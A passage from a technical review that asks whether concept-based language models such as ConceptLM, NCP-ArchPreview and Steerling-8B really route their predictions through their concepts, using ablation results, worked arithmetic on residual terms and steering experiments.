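Such tests are feasible. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models (2026)* describes ablating, isolating and transferring a concept subspace inside language models. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models (2026)* reports each concept's effect on the output separately from the concept's accuracy, in models that perform control tasks. Tack and colleagues changed concept scores in a trained model to steer its text, but this is weak evidence that the model ordinarily relies on those scores.

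### ConceptLM: predicting the next four tokens' hidden states

ConceptLM needs no second model because it makes concepts out of its own hidden states. It averages the hidden states of every four tokens into one chunk vector, and a small concept module reads the past chunk vectors and predicts the next. The module builds its prediction from codebooks, which are lists of vectors that training fits to the chunk vectors. It divides the prediction into segments, and segment $s$ is a weighted sum of 64 codebook entries $e_n^s$:

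$$\hat c^{\,s} = \sum_{n=1}^{64} w_n^s\, e_n^s .$$

The concept loss is the squared distance between the predicted chunk vector and the actual one. The model adds the predicted vector to the hidden states it uses to predict that chunk's four tokens. The decoder, made up of all the remaining token layers, then processes the sum.

The concept module makes its prediction before the chunk begins. By the time the model predicts the fourth token of the chunk, its hidden states reflect three tokens that the module hadn't seen. So the predicted concept never contains information that the hidden states lack, and it becomes more outdated with each token. If the decoder relies on the concept, we might expect a swap to have the largest effect on the first token of a chunk and the smallest on the fourth.

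The meaning of "concept" also depends on where the module sits. In the main GPT-2 experiments, the concept module comes before the first layer. The hidden states there are the vectors that represent individual tokens, so the "next concept" is the average of the next four token vectors. A model that predicts it well has predicted a blend of upcoming tokens, much as a CoCoMix label partly reflects the next token. The bypass in these models runs through every layer of an ordinary GPT-2, which can produce text without any concepts. In the versions based on two other model families, Pythia and Llama, one layer comes before the module and the rest follow it.

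*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* reports results from leaving out the concept losses but keeping the architecture. One loss fits the codebooks to the chunk vectors, and the other trains the concept module to predict the next chunk. The researchers used a Pythia model with about 160 million parameters and trained each version on 30 billion tokens. The first row of the table shows an ordinary model with two more token layers in place of the concept module.

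| Model | Average accuracy, nine benchmarks | Perplexity on web text | Average perplexity, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more token layers, no concept module | 40.1% | 12.77 | 71.35 |
| Concept module, neither loss | 39.6% | 12.64 | 69.28 |
| Codebook loss only | 39.8% | 12.62 | 75.64 |
| Concept-prediction loss only | 39.5% | 13.21 | 76.30 |
| Both losses (ConceptLM) | 40.3% | 12.64 | 68.13 |

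(The first average perplexity is the mean of the four scores in the paper, which prints 59.80 instead. The individual accuracies in the second and third rows average 39.4%, slightly less than the printed figures.)

On web text, the full model and the one with neither concept loss have the same perplexity, 12.64. The gains on other tests are small, and the average perplexity depends mostly on one test with values near 200. The table gives only one result per version, so we can't tell how much the scores vary between runs.

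The model with neither loss still passes a vector from the concept module to the decoder, and the token loss trains that vector to be useful. Its decoder may rely heavily on the vector, although nothing trained the vector to predict a concept. So even if removing the concept vector from ConceptLM had a large effect, that wouldn't show that the effect comes from predicting concepts. Running the same test on the model with neither loss would be a good control.

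Some evidence suggests that concept prediction itself contributes. In this Pythia model, the concept-prediction loss trains the concept module and the little that comes before it, but not the decoder, so any benefit from the loss must reach the decoder through the concept vector or the output of the first layer. But when the researchers moved the module deeper, average perplexity was lowest with nine layers before it and three after. They suggest this placement works well because the concept loss then trains more of the early layers. Those layers also produce the hidden states that bypass the concept module, so in this version the benefit doesn't have to pass through the predicted concepts.

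Average benchmark accuracy was almost the same with a concept vocabulary of 8 entries per codebook (40.0%) as with 256 (40.3%), although perplexity varied more. This might suggest that the decoder doesn't rely on fine distinctions between concepts, but eight entries per codebook still allow many combinations, and the model can adapt to them during training.

ContextLM, an earlier model, also passes chunk-level predictions to a decoder, but it has no explicit concept vocabulary or concept-prediction target. With the largest GPT-2 design (1.5 billion parameters), ConceptLM averaged 45.1% on the nine benchmarks, ContextLM averaged 45.0%, and an ordinary model with extra layers to match ConceptLM's size averaged 43.5%. Most of ConceptLM's advantage over the ordinary model therefore appears without explicit concepts. ContextLM also had a lower average perplexity than ConceptLM, 25.93 compared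 with 26.38. ConceptLM did better at some smaller sizes. For example, a Pythia version with 160 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 42.9%, compared with 42.0% for ContextLM.

The researchers also added a concept module to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. Llama had already learned to predict tokens without the module, so, like the small model that started with $w_h = 1$, it may have had little reason to use the new concepts. The expanded Llama averaged 47.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for the original after training on the same text. We would expect a difference this small if the model had learned to work around the new vector, but also if it used the vector for work it could previously do without it.

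### NCP-ArchPreview and its extra paths

NCP-ArchPreview is a much larger model that uses the same idea, and its developers trained it on 5.73 trillion tokens. It has 16 token layers before the concept vector enters and 16 after, plus eight layers in the concept module. The design follows OLMo-3-7B, an openly released language model.

As in ConceptLM, the decoder always receives a weighted average of codebook entries, not a discrete choice, although the developers call the concepts discrete. The model has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each, and the weights in each codebook sum to 1, so the vector can vary in up to $32 \times 127 = 4{,}064$ of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The codebooks limit the range of possible vectors but hardly reduce the number of dimensions that can carry information.

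The decoder also receives information through paths other than the addition of the concept vector $b_t$ to the hidden state. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes connections that carry the states of the early token layers directly to later ones, and others that carry the concept module's internal states to the decoder without passing through the codebooks. The decoder could therefore depend heavily on the concept module but very little on the concepts the module predicts. Swapping $b_t$ alone would test the decoder's reliance on the predicted concepts, and swapping $b_t$ together with the module's internal states would test its reliance on the module as a whole.

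The largest published gains, from NCP-ArchPreview, don't isolate the effect of the concepts. The model reached OLMo-3-7B's final training loss after 51.3% of the tokens, and its benchmark average was 2.45 points higher after the first training stage, but it is also larger, with 8.9 billion parameters. Its developers also trained an ordinary model of matching size for 200 billion tokens. NCP-ArchPreview came close to that model's loss with 85% of the computation, but did not beat it. This result supports the claim that the design is efficient, but doesn't show how the finished model uses its concepts.

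In the same set of short runs, the developers added the concept module, then the extra connections, then the concept-prediction loss. The training loss fell with each addition. The report shows the loss curves but doesn't give the size of each drop.

It does give numbers for smaller models. In a version with about 3 billion parameters, the concept module and its losses together lowered the average loss by 0.0098, compared with an ordinary model that had the same kind of extra connections and used about the same computation. The concept version had more layers, so its additional parameters may account for part of this. In a 1-billion-parameter version that already had a concept module, adding the connections lowered the loss by 0.0323. The two figures come from different model sizes and different stretches of training, so the comparison is rough, but the extra connections seem to help at least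 as much as predicting concepts.

The most informative experiment for our question is one that the developers ran for a different purpose. They took a trained NCP-ArchPreview, froze nearly all of it, and retrained only the codebooks and the heads that choose weights for the entries. These make up 17 million of the 8.9 billion parameters. They did this separately for three kinds of task:

| Task | Before | After |
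|---|---|---|
| Code, average of four benchmarks | 30.0% | 32.7% |
| Mathematics, average of two benchmarks | 30.6% | 34.8% |
| Trivia questions, exact answers | 40.3% | 49.5% |

Since nothing else changed, every improvement must come from a change in the predicted concepts. The frozen decoder clearly responds to them enough to change many answers. This is stronger evidence than comparing models that differ throughout.

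But the retraining fitted the concept vectors to new tasks, so it measures what the path can do after optimisation. The original predictions might have contributed much less. Because the model adds the concept vector to the hidden state, a retrained vector can also have the same effect as changing the hidden state directly, and a decoder that had made little use of the original concepts could still respond to that change. To measure normal use, the developers would have to replace the concepts in the model as it was before this retraining.

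They also gave the concept module's states to a separate, smaller model that drafts several tokens at a time for the large model to check. When the smaller model had these states, the large model accepted an average of 6.18 tokens per round, up from 5.93. Another network can evidently extract information from the states that helps it predict tokens, but, as with a successful probe, this doesn't show what NCP-ArchPreview's own decoder does with them.

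An ablation should replace $b_t$ with an average vector or a prediction from another passage, not zeros, because the decoder has seen zeros only at the start of a passage. The developers have released checkpoints from every 100,000 steps of the first training stage, so other researchers could use this test to see whether the model relies more or less on its concepts as training goes on.

### Large Concept Models

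According to *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Large Concept Models work on whole sentences instead of tokens. Each sentence is represented by an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The model predicts the embedding of the next sentence, and a separate decoder turns it into words.

If the decoder receives only that embedding, the design is much closer to a closed bottleneck than CoCoMix, ConceptLM or NCP-ArchPreview are. But the "concept" is then a dense vector that has to contain nearly all of the sentence's content, so knowing that the sentence depends on it doesn't show which ideas in the vector led to which words.

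## How much of Steerling-8B's output passes through its named concepts?

Nobody seems to have published the share of Steerling-8B's output that passes through its named concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% to 89% of the logits in the model's later versions, but they count named and discovered concepts together. That percentage is also weaker evidence of computing through concepts than it seems, because the residual term compensates for any errors in the concept parts. The model would write the same text even if its concept predictions were arbitrary.

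Steerling-8B is still easier to examine than CoCoMix or NCP-ArchPreview, because simple arithmetic gives each concept's exact part of a logit.

### The concept layer

Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts out fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the position it is most confident about. The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer and does the following at each position:

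1. Two small networks read the hidden state $h$. One gives each of the 33,732 named concepts a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1, and the other gives each of the 101,196 discovered concepts a strength $u_j$.
2. The layer keeps the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones, and ignores the rest.
3. Every concept has a learned vector as long as $h$, written $K_i$ or $U_j$. The layer multiplies each vector by its concept's strength and adds up the results, separately for named and discovered concepts.
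4. It subtracts both sums from $h$ to get the residual term $\varepsilon$, then adds all three parts together to give $\bar h$.

$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j .$$

Each logit is then a sum of at most 160 concept terms and one residual term. To explain a chunk of text, Madsen and colleagues add up each concept's terms over the tokens in the chunk and rank the concepts by their totals.

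None of the 32 transformer layers receives the concept strengths, so even a perfect explanation of this kind would cover only the last step, from the hidden state to the logits, and not how the model arrived at the hidden state. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They promise answers to particular questions about an output, and they call Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model" in their summary of the work.

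An earlier version of the design, presented by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had no residual term. It passed only $\hat k + \hat u$ to the output layer, and they described the direct path from $h$ to the logits as removed. This was a closed bottleneck, although most of its concepts had no names in advance. The residual term in Steerling-8B restores the direct path, yet Madsen and colleagues describe their architecture as one that forces every prediction through a concept representation.

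### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes its explanations meet five conditions. Conditions 1 to 3 make up causal faithfulness, and conditions 4 and 5 make up semantic faithfulness.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B is meant to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation of the logit | The concept layer adds every concept's term into $\bar h$ |
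| 2. Agreement | The explanation predicts how an edit will change the logit, within a set tolerance | Each term is a known number, so the prediction is exact |
| 3. Validity | Edits stay within what training prepared the model for | Edits use concept strengths that the model really produces |
| 4. Interpretation | The human descriptions correctly state what the variables encode | Labels fix the names before training, and the concept loss ties the variables to them |
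| 5. Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Extra losses and dropout discourage the model from relying on $\varepsilon$ |

(For explanations in terms of input tokens, validity comes from the mask. The model has met masked tokens throughout training, so masking a word is a familiar way of removing it.)

Steerling-8B's developers argue that an additive concept layer automatically gives nativeness and exact agreement, with a tolerance of zero. For interpretation, they rely on the human study of concept names and on scores for how well each concept's favoured tokens match its name. For coverage, they measure concept contribution, the share of each logit that comes from concepts.

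### Why the concept predictions can't change the sum

In a small example, the hidden state has two entries, $h = (3, 1)$, and a token has the vector $W_y = (1, 1)$. An ordinary model would give this token a logit of $3 + 1 = 4$. The named part is $(2, 0)$ and the discovered part is $(0.5, 0.5)$. We then replace the named part with $(-1, 4)$, which is unrelated to the passage, and the layer computes $\varepsilon$ as usual.

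| | Original named part | Arbitrary named part |
|---|---|---|
| Named part $\hat k$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(-1, 4)$ |
| Discovered part $\hat u$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
| Residual term $\varepsilon$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(3.5, -3.5)$ |
| Sum $\bar h$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
| Named, discovered and residual terms of the logit | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Logit | 4 | 4 |
| Concept contribution | 75% | 100% |

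The sum is $h$ in both columns, so every token's logit is unchanged. The arbitrary named part gets a perfect score for concept contribution because the two entries of the residual happen to cancel for this token. That residual is longer than the hidden state (4.9 compared with 3.2).

Because $\bar h = h$, if nothing is being edited, the concept layer could be deleted and the hidden state connected directly to the output layer without changing the logits, apart from rounding. The design of Ismail and colleagues doesn't allow this. Without $\varepsilon$, the same replacement would change the logit of a second token, whose vector is $(1, -1)$, from 2 to $-5$.

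This weakens the case for nativeness. The concept layer adds the named part to the sum, but it also subtracts the same vector when it computes $\varepsilon$. The named part therefore affects the logit through two paths, and their effects cancel exactly. The 2 in the table is the effect of the direct path alone, with $\varepsilon$ held fixed.

The explanation's predictions still match the changes in the logit when the named part is arbitrary, so a match can't distinguish a meaningful named part from an arbitrary one. If we hold $\varepsilon$ fixed and halve the named part, the explanation predicts that the logit will fall by 1 with the original values, and the logit falls from 4 to 3. With the arbitrary values, the explanation predicts a fall of 1.5, and the logit falls from 4 to 2.5. Both predictions are exact because the logit is a plain sum.

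The released model keeps the residual term when it generates text. In the description published with its inference code, Guide Labs says the term is added back before the output layer and calls it a "small correction term for reconstruction fidelity". Ismail and colleagues proposed editing a concept by setting its strength to zero inside the layer, which worked in their design because no residual could undo the change. Madsen and colleagues instead steer the model by changing the hidden state before the concept layer. To suppress a concept, they also subtract a fixed amount from the logits of the tokens it favours, whether or not the concept was active. Neither operation changes a concept's strength while holding the rest of the sum fixed.

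The design is reasonable if the named part describes something already in the hidden state $h$, even if it doesn't act on $h$. For example, if the transformer adds the vector for "legal language" to $h$ whenever a passage uses legal language, then subtracting that vector with $\varepsilon$ fixed is a sensible way to estimate what the output would be without the concept. But we can't tell from the equation for $\bar h$ whether $h$ contains the named part.

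### What concept contribution measures

Write $n_y$, $d_y$ and $r_y$ for the named, discovered and residual terms of the logit of token $y$. Madsen and colleagues define concept contribution as

$$\frac{|n_y| + |d_y|}{|n_y| + |d_y| + |r_y|}$$

and average it over predictions on text that the model didn't train on. It rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining. It was 0.876 after mid-training, a shorter second stage on different data, and 0.893 after instruction training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, gives it as over 84% and concludes that the model isn't just using the residual to make its predictions.

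The formula ignores signs, so even random terms get a fairly high score. If the named and discovered terms of a logit were independent, normally distributed random numbers with the same typical size, and much larger than the logit itself, the residual would have to cancel them, and the average concept contribution would be about 0.61. The 0.62 from early in pretraining is close to this baseline, so we can conclude little from it. The later values are clearly above the baseline.

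But a high score can also come from concept terms that cancel each other. If the named term is $+20$, the discovered term is $-20$ and the residual is 4, the logit is 4. Concept contribution is 91%, although removing both concept terms together would leave the logit at 4.

One of the smaller experiments suggests that concept contribution mostly tracks how well the concept layer can reconstruct the hidden state $h$. Storing a separate vector for each discovered concept takes a lot of memory, so Steerling-8B builds these vectors from a shared set of 256 directions. Madsen and colleagues compared the two approaches in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Concept contribution was about 0.90 with separate vectors and 0.80 with shared directions, which can describe less of $h$ and so leave more of it in the residual. The two versions showed no visible difference in validation loss, in two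 benchmarks or in how well the named concepts matched their favoured tokens.

This matters for the claim that interpretability improves with scale. Among the smaller diffusion models with a concept layer, concept contribution rose by about 7 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Madsen and colleagues fitted curves to these models and extrapolated to Steerling-8B:

| Fit | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Forecast | Measured | Limit at unlimited scale |
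|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
| Model size and training tokens | 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.864 |

Both forecasts are within 0.04 of the measured value, but the first curve has the share rising to 100%, while the second, which fits the data much better, has it levelling off at about 86%. Steerling-8B has already slightly exceeded that limit. Madsen and colleagues describe the share as rising towards 100%, which agrees only with the first curve.

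The extrapolation is also long. The compute budgets for the models with a concept layer cover a 31-fold range, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The upward trend is probably real, but a larger model could improve its score just by learning to reconstruct its hidden states more completely.

### Named and discovered concepts share one score

Madsen and colleagues don't report separate contributions for the named and discovered parts, so a score of 0.876 is compatible with any named share from 0 to 0.876. If the named part in the example above shrank from $(2, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0)$ and the discovered part grew from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(2.3, 0.5)$, the residual, the logit and the 75% concept contribution would stay the same, but the named concepts would supply 5% of the logit instead of 50%.

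A named concept's effect depends on its strength and on the direction and length of its vector. For the strengths, Guide Labs reports that the model detects named concepts with an area under the ROC curve of 96.2%, which is far more informative than the concept loss. The announcement doesn't explain whether this is an average over concepts or a single figure for all of them pooled. A predictor that knows only how common each concept is could get a high pooled score without reading the text. If a tenth of the concepts account for 90% of the labels, it could reach about 90%. The alignment score covers the directions, but no published score covers the lengths, so we can't tell how much the named concepts add to the output.

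The training losses don't settle this either. One of them, the reconstruction loss, trains the discovered part to match whatever the labelled concepts leave over:

$$\hat u \approx h - \hat k^{\mathrm{GT}} .$$

Here $\hat k^{\mathrm{GT}}$ is the named part computed with every concept's strength set to its label. Madsen and colleagues present this loss as a way to push the residual to zero. It may well do that, but the discovered part can then compensate for a bad named part, just as the residual did. With the arbitrary named part $(-1, 4)$, the target for the discovered part is $(3, 1) - (-1, 4) = (4, -3)$. If the discovered part learns this, the residual is exactly zero, concept contribution is 100%, and removing the residual changes nothing, even though the named part is still meaningless.

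A discovered part that matched its target perfectly would also leave an odd residual. Substituting the target into the definition of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = h - \hat k - (h - \hat k^{\mathrm{GT}}) = \hat k^{\mathrm{GT}} - \hat k .$$

The residual would be the error in the model's concept predictions. Suppose a passage is labelled "legal language" but the model gives the concept a strength of 0. The residual would then contain the vector for "legal language", which would still affect the choice of words, but the explanation would list the concept as absent.

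The reconstruction loss updates only the network behind the discovered concepts, so it teaches them to describe the hidden state without changing it. A sparse autoencoder does much the same thing. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, made this comparison soon after the release and raised the concern that the model might look interpretable without its concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is an opinion, not a test, but the identity $\bar h = h$ shows that the concern is reasonable.

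Discovered concepts also get their names after training, as sparse autoencoder features do. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes projecting each concept's vector onto the vocabulary and naming the concept after the highest-scoring tokens. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. Most discovered concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, while most named ones score between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated both groups similarly for crispness and usefulness. Many discovered concepts may therefore be understandable, but no label fixed their meaning in advance, so the interpretation condition is much harder to establish for them.

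### A condition that would rule out arbitrary concepts

The independence loss does more than the reconstruction loss to protect the named part. It penalises covariance between the named and discovered parts, meaning any tendency for them to vary together. In mid-training, Madsen and colleagues added a second penalty, on covariance between the named part and the residual. If both penalties reached zero, we would have

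$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, \hat k) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat k, \hat k) + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat u, \hat k) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, \hat k) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat k, \hat k) .$$

This condition means that when the named part changes from one token to another, the hidden state changes by the same amount on average. A named part unrelated to $h$ can't meet it, because the discovered part and the residual would have to cancel the named part, and so would vary with it. Meeting this condition is therefore much better evidence that the named part isn't arbitrary than a small residual is.

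The published results don't show how close Steerling-8B comes to meeting it. Madsen and colleagues report the covariance penalty only between the named and discovered parts, not between the named part and the residual. The penalty was 1.907 after pretraining, 1.546 after mid-training and 2.863 after instruction training, so instruction training, the stage with the highest concept contribution, also had the most overlap between named and discovered concepts. The penalty also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If every named vector shrank to a thousandth of its length while the discovered part stayed the same, the penalty would fall by a factor of a million. A low value could therefore mean either that the named part is independent of the discovered part or that it is tiny. Dividing by the variances of the two parts would distinguish these cases.

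### A small residual can choose the word

Concept contribution looks at one token's logit at a time, but a model chooses between tokens, and only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Suppose Steerling-8B is filling in the word after "The judge sentenced the" (the numbers are invented):

| Part of the logit | "defendant" | "company" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 4.8 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
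| Discovered | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Residual | 1.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Total | 10.0 | 8.0 | +2.0 |
| Concept contribution | 88% | 88% | |

Concepts account for 88% of the logits of both "defendant" and "company", about the same as Steerling-8B's average. "Defendant" is about seven times as likely as "company", but the named concepts slightly favour "company" and the discovered ones favour neither. The whole advantage of "defendant" comes from the residual, without which "company" would be more likely.

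The ranked list of concepts that explains a chunk can have the same problem. The ranking uses only the word that the model chose, so a concept that adds 5 to the logits of both words ranks high even though it had no influence on the choice between them.

A better measure would split the difference between the chosen token $a$ and its closest rival $b$:

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \hat k^\top (W_a - W_b) + \hat u^\top (W_a - W_b) + \varepsilon^\top (W_a - W_b) .$$

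Keeping the signs shows whether each part counted for or against the chosen token. In the example, the three terms are $-0.4$, $0$ and $+2.4$.

When Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks changed little. If the residual regularly determined the model's answers on those benchmarks, the scores should have fallen. This is better evidence than concept contribution that the two concept parts together hold most of what these tasks require. Guide Labs concludes only that the model relies mostly on concepts "both supervised or discovered", so the result doesn't measure the share of the named concepts alone.

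A researcher could measure that share by swapping only the named part between passages, holding the other two parts fixed, and recording how much the model's loss rises. The weights are public, and the test doesn't need the training code, which Guide Labs hasn't released. But no one seems to have published results from this test, or from any independent test of how the released model uses its concepts.

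## Does successful steering show that the model normally uses its concepts?

Steering means pushing a concept up or down while a model generates text. The text may then turn towards the concept. To conclude from this that the model normally uses the concept to write, we must also assume that the push is about as large as the changes that occur in ordinary text, and that it enters the model where the concept normally acts. The size of the push alone can mislead us. In the small model that computed $0.2c + 0.8h$, forcing $c$ to 10 changed the score more than making the whole passage legal did.

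### Large pushes and natural ones

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the size of an effective steering intervention with the size of the changes a model makes by itself. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task and then a new item. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. The researchers also made a shuffled version of each prompt, which paired the examples with the wrong answers and so no longer demonstrated the task. They built a steering vector from correct prompts, added it to the last token's hidden state at one layer while the model processed the shuffled prompt, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer.

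For comparison, they copied in the hidden states the model produces on the correct prompt. Copying them at the chosen layer and every later layer counts as 100%.

| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hidden states at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural hidden state at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector shrunk to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

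At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for the correct and shuffled prompts. Steering therefore worked where the model's own change between those prompts had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task and scaled to the same length worked at least as well as the right one. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose settings where steering was strong, so we don't know how common this result is.

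They also found an edit that the model did compute with. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depends on the order of the moves. Then they flipped the model's internal representation of that bit at one position without changing the printed text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the flipped state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than a change of topic, because the same edit leads to different answers depending on the next move, as it should if later layers use the edited value as the current state.

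In the first version of the task, adding a steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, not far below the 80% for the precise edit. Yet at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the precise edit used. This difference might not have been apparent from the answers alone.

### Steering CoCoMix

CoCoMix's steering acts at the right place to test whether the model uses its concepts. Tack and colleagues multiplied the score of one chosen concept by factors between −10 and 10 while their 386-million-parameter model generated text. After "The best platform for buying tickets is the", the unsteered model continued with a "vernacular ticketing system". When they raised a concept for website addresses, the model named Ticketmaster.com. GPT-2 also produced a web address when they raised the same feature in the sparse autoencoder fitted to it, which suggests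 that the concept kept its meaning when CoCoMix learned it.

Tack and colleagues show selected examples for six concepts and give no success rate. They describe the outputs as matching the concepts, but one example is unconvincing. When they turned up a concept for phones, the model continued "Latent concept modeling is a" with a passage about data in a relational database.

The edit changes the inserted concept vector but not the hidden state beside it, so any effect on the next token must pass through the concept vector. The successful examples are therefore evidence that the later layers respond to this vector, but they don't show how much it matters at its usual size. Suppose a concept normally adds 0.3 to the logit of "website", which raises the word's odds by 35%. If the later layers respond in proportion, making the concept 10 times stronger adds another 2.7 to the logit and makes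 the odds about 15 times higher. A concept with a minor role in ordinary text could therefore determine the topic when it is amplified.

Multiplying the concept's part of the vector by 0 would be more informative than multiplying it by 10. If that part were removed on passages where the model already predicts the concept, the change in the next token's probability would measure how much the model ordinarily uses the concept.

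### Steerling-8B's scores

Madsen and colleagues tested steering more systematically. They picked 72 named concepts at random and had Steerling-8B generate 128 tokens from a fixed prompt. A language model then gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for fluency and coherence. They combined the two average scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

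| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training run, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Same run with steering practice, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training with steering practice, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

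In the pretrained model, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text, so prompting had the better harmonic mean. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a post for Guide Labs, reports an earlier benchmark that used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The results of the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable because their unsteered quality scores differ so much.

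Both benchmarks provide strong evidence that steering changes the text. But they score only the finished text, so they can't show which part of the model steering worked through.

### How the push reaches the words

Nguyen attributes this control to the concept module, in which every logit is a linear function of the concepts. The steering operation doesn't need the module, however. Madsen and colleagues take the concept's vector $K_c$, scale it to length 1, and add it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

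$$e_c = \frac{K_c}{\lVert K_c\rVert}, \qquad h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma e_c \quad \text{for } l \ge L_{\text{inj}} .$$

They set the strength $\gamma$ separately for each concept:

$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y e_c^\top W_y} .$$

With this setting, adding $\gamma e_c$ once to the final hidden state would raise the logit of the concept's top token by the fixed amount $\tau$. The formula doesn't use the concept's predicted strength $k_c$, and it doesn't limit the push to how far the hidden state moves along $e_c$ in ordinary text. Repeating the addition across layers can make the push even larger. For example, starting at layer 17 of 32 would mean 16 additions.

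Let $\delta$ be the total change in the final hidden state. Because the residual term makes the concept layer's output equal to its input, each logit changes by $\delta^\top W_y$ whatever the concept head does. Suppose steering adds $8e_c$ for "legal language", that $e_c^\top W_y$ is 0.5 for "defendant", and that $K_c$ has length 10. (The numbers are invented, and the discovered concepts stay the same.)

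| Response of the "legal language" head | Change in named part | Change in residual | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.8 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | +5 | −1 | +4 |

The logit of "defendant" rises by the same amount in all three cases. In the first, "legal language" would get no credit for the word in the model's own explanation, even though steering along that concept's vector produced it. Madsen and colleagues describe the boosted activation as passing through the concept module and raising the logits of suitable words. But the logits would rise by the same amount if the activation stayed at zero.

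Steering scores also can't measure how much the named concepts contribute. Steering scales every vector to length 1, so the altered Steerling-8B with its named vectors multiplied by 0.001 would get the same steering scores as the original.

### Concepts that stayed at zero

In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never activated at any injection strength. Madsen and colleagues report that $k_c$ stayed near zero throughout generation and describe this as a problem with less frequent concepts. Injection can fail this way because the network that detects a concept and the vector that expresses it are separate sets of weights, so adding the vector to the hidden state may not trigger the detector.

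If the text still moved towards those concepts, that would be direct evidence that steering can bypass the concept head. The published scores are averages over all 72 concepts, so they don't show whether this happened. If the inactive third was 24 of the 72 and their concept score stayed at the unsteered level of 0.033, the other 48 would have to average 1.59 to give the reported 1.072, which is high but possible on a scale that ends at 2. If steering worked equally well for both groups, each would average about 1.07.

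When Madsen and colleagues computed the harmonic mean for each sample and then averaged, the pretrained model scored 0.843 instead of 1.020. This gap means that the balance between concept and quality varied across samples. We would expect that if a group of concepts had no effect on the text, but also if some pushes were so strong that they produced garbled text about the right topic, so the second average doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

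The arithmetic of the concept layer suggests that steering should have changed the text, unless the transformer's later layers cancelled its effect. But if the model had written several sentences about a concept, a working detector should have picked it up. A detector that stayed near zero suggests either that the text never turned to the concept or that the detector couldn't recognise it. Listing each concept's text score beside its highest $k_c$ would show which. Even a clear bypass here would be evidence only about steering, because ordinary text might depend on other paths.

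### Training on injected concepts

Madsen and colleagues put the poor response down to the pretrained model never having met an injected concept. They therefore added steering practice to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens. They injected each concept's vector at the masked positions labelled with it and trained the model with two extra losses:

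$$\mathcal L_{\text{respond}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\ln k_{c,t}, \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{express}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\ln \sum_{y\in\mathcal T_c} p_t(y) .$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of injected positions. The respond loss pushes the concept's predicted strength towards 1. The express loss increases the total probability of $\mathcal T_c$, a set of tokens that are unusually frequent in text labelled with the concept. The ordinary token loss stayed on to keep the text coherent, while the concept, reconstruction and independence losses were off. Four such phases, each lasting 90 steps, took place near the start of mid-training.

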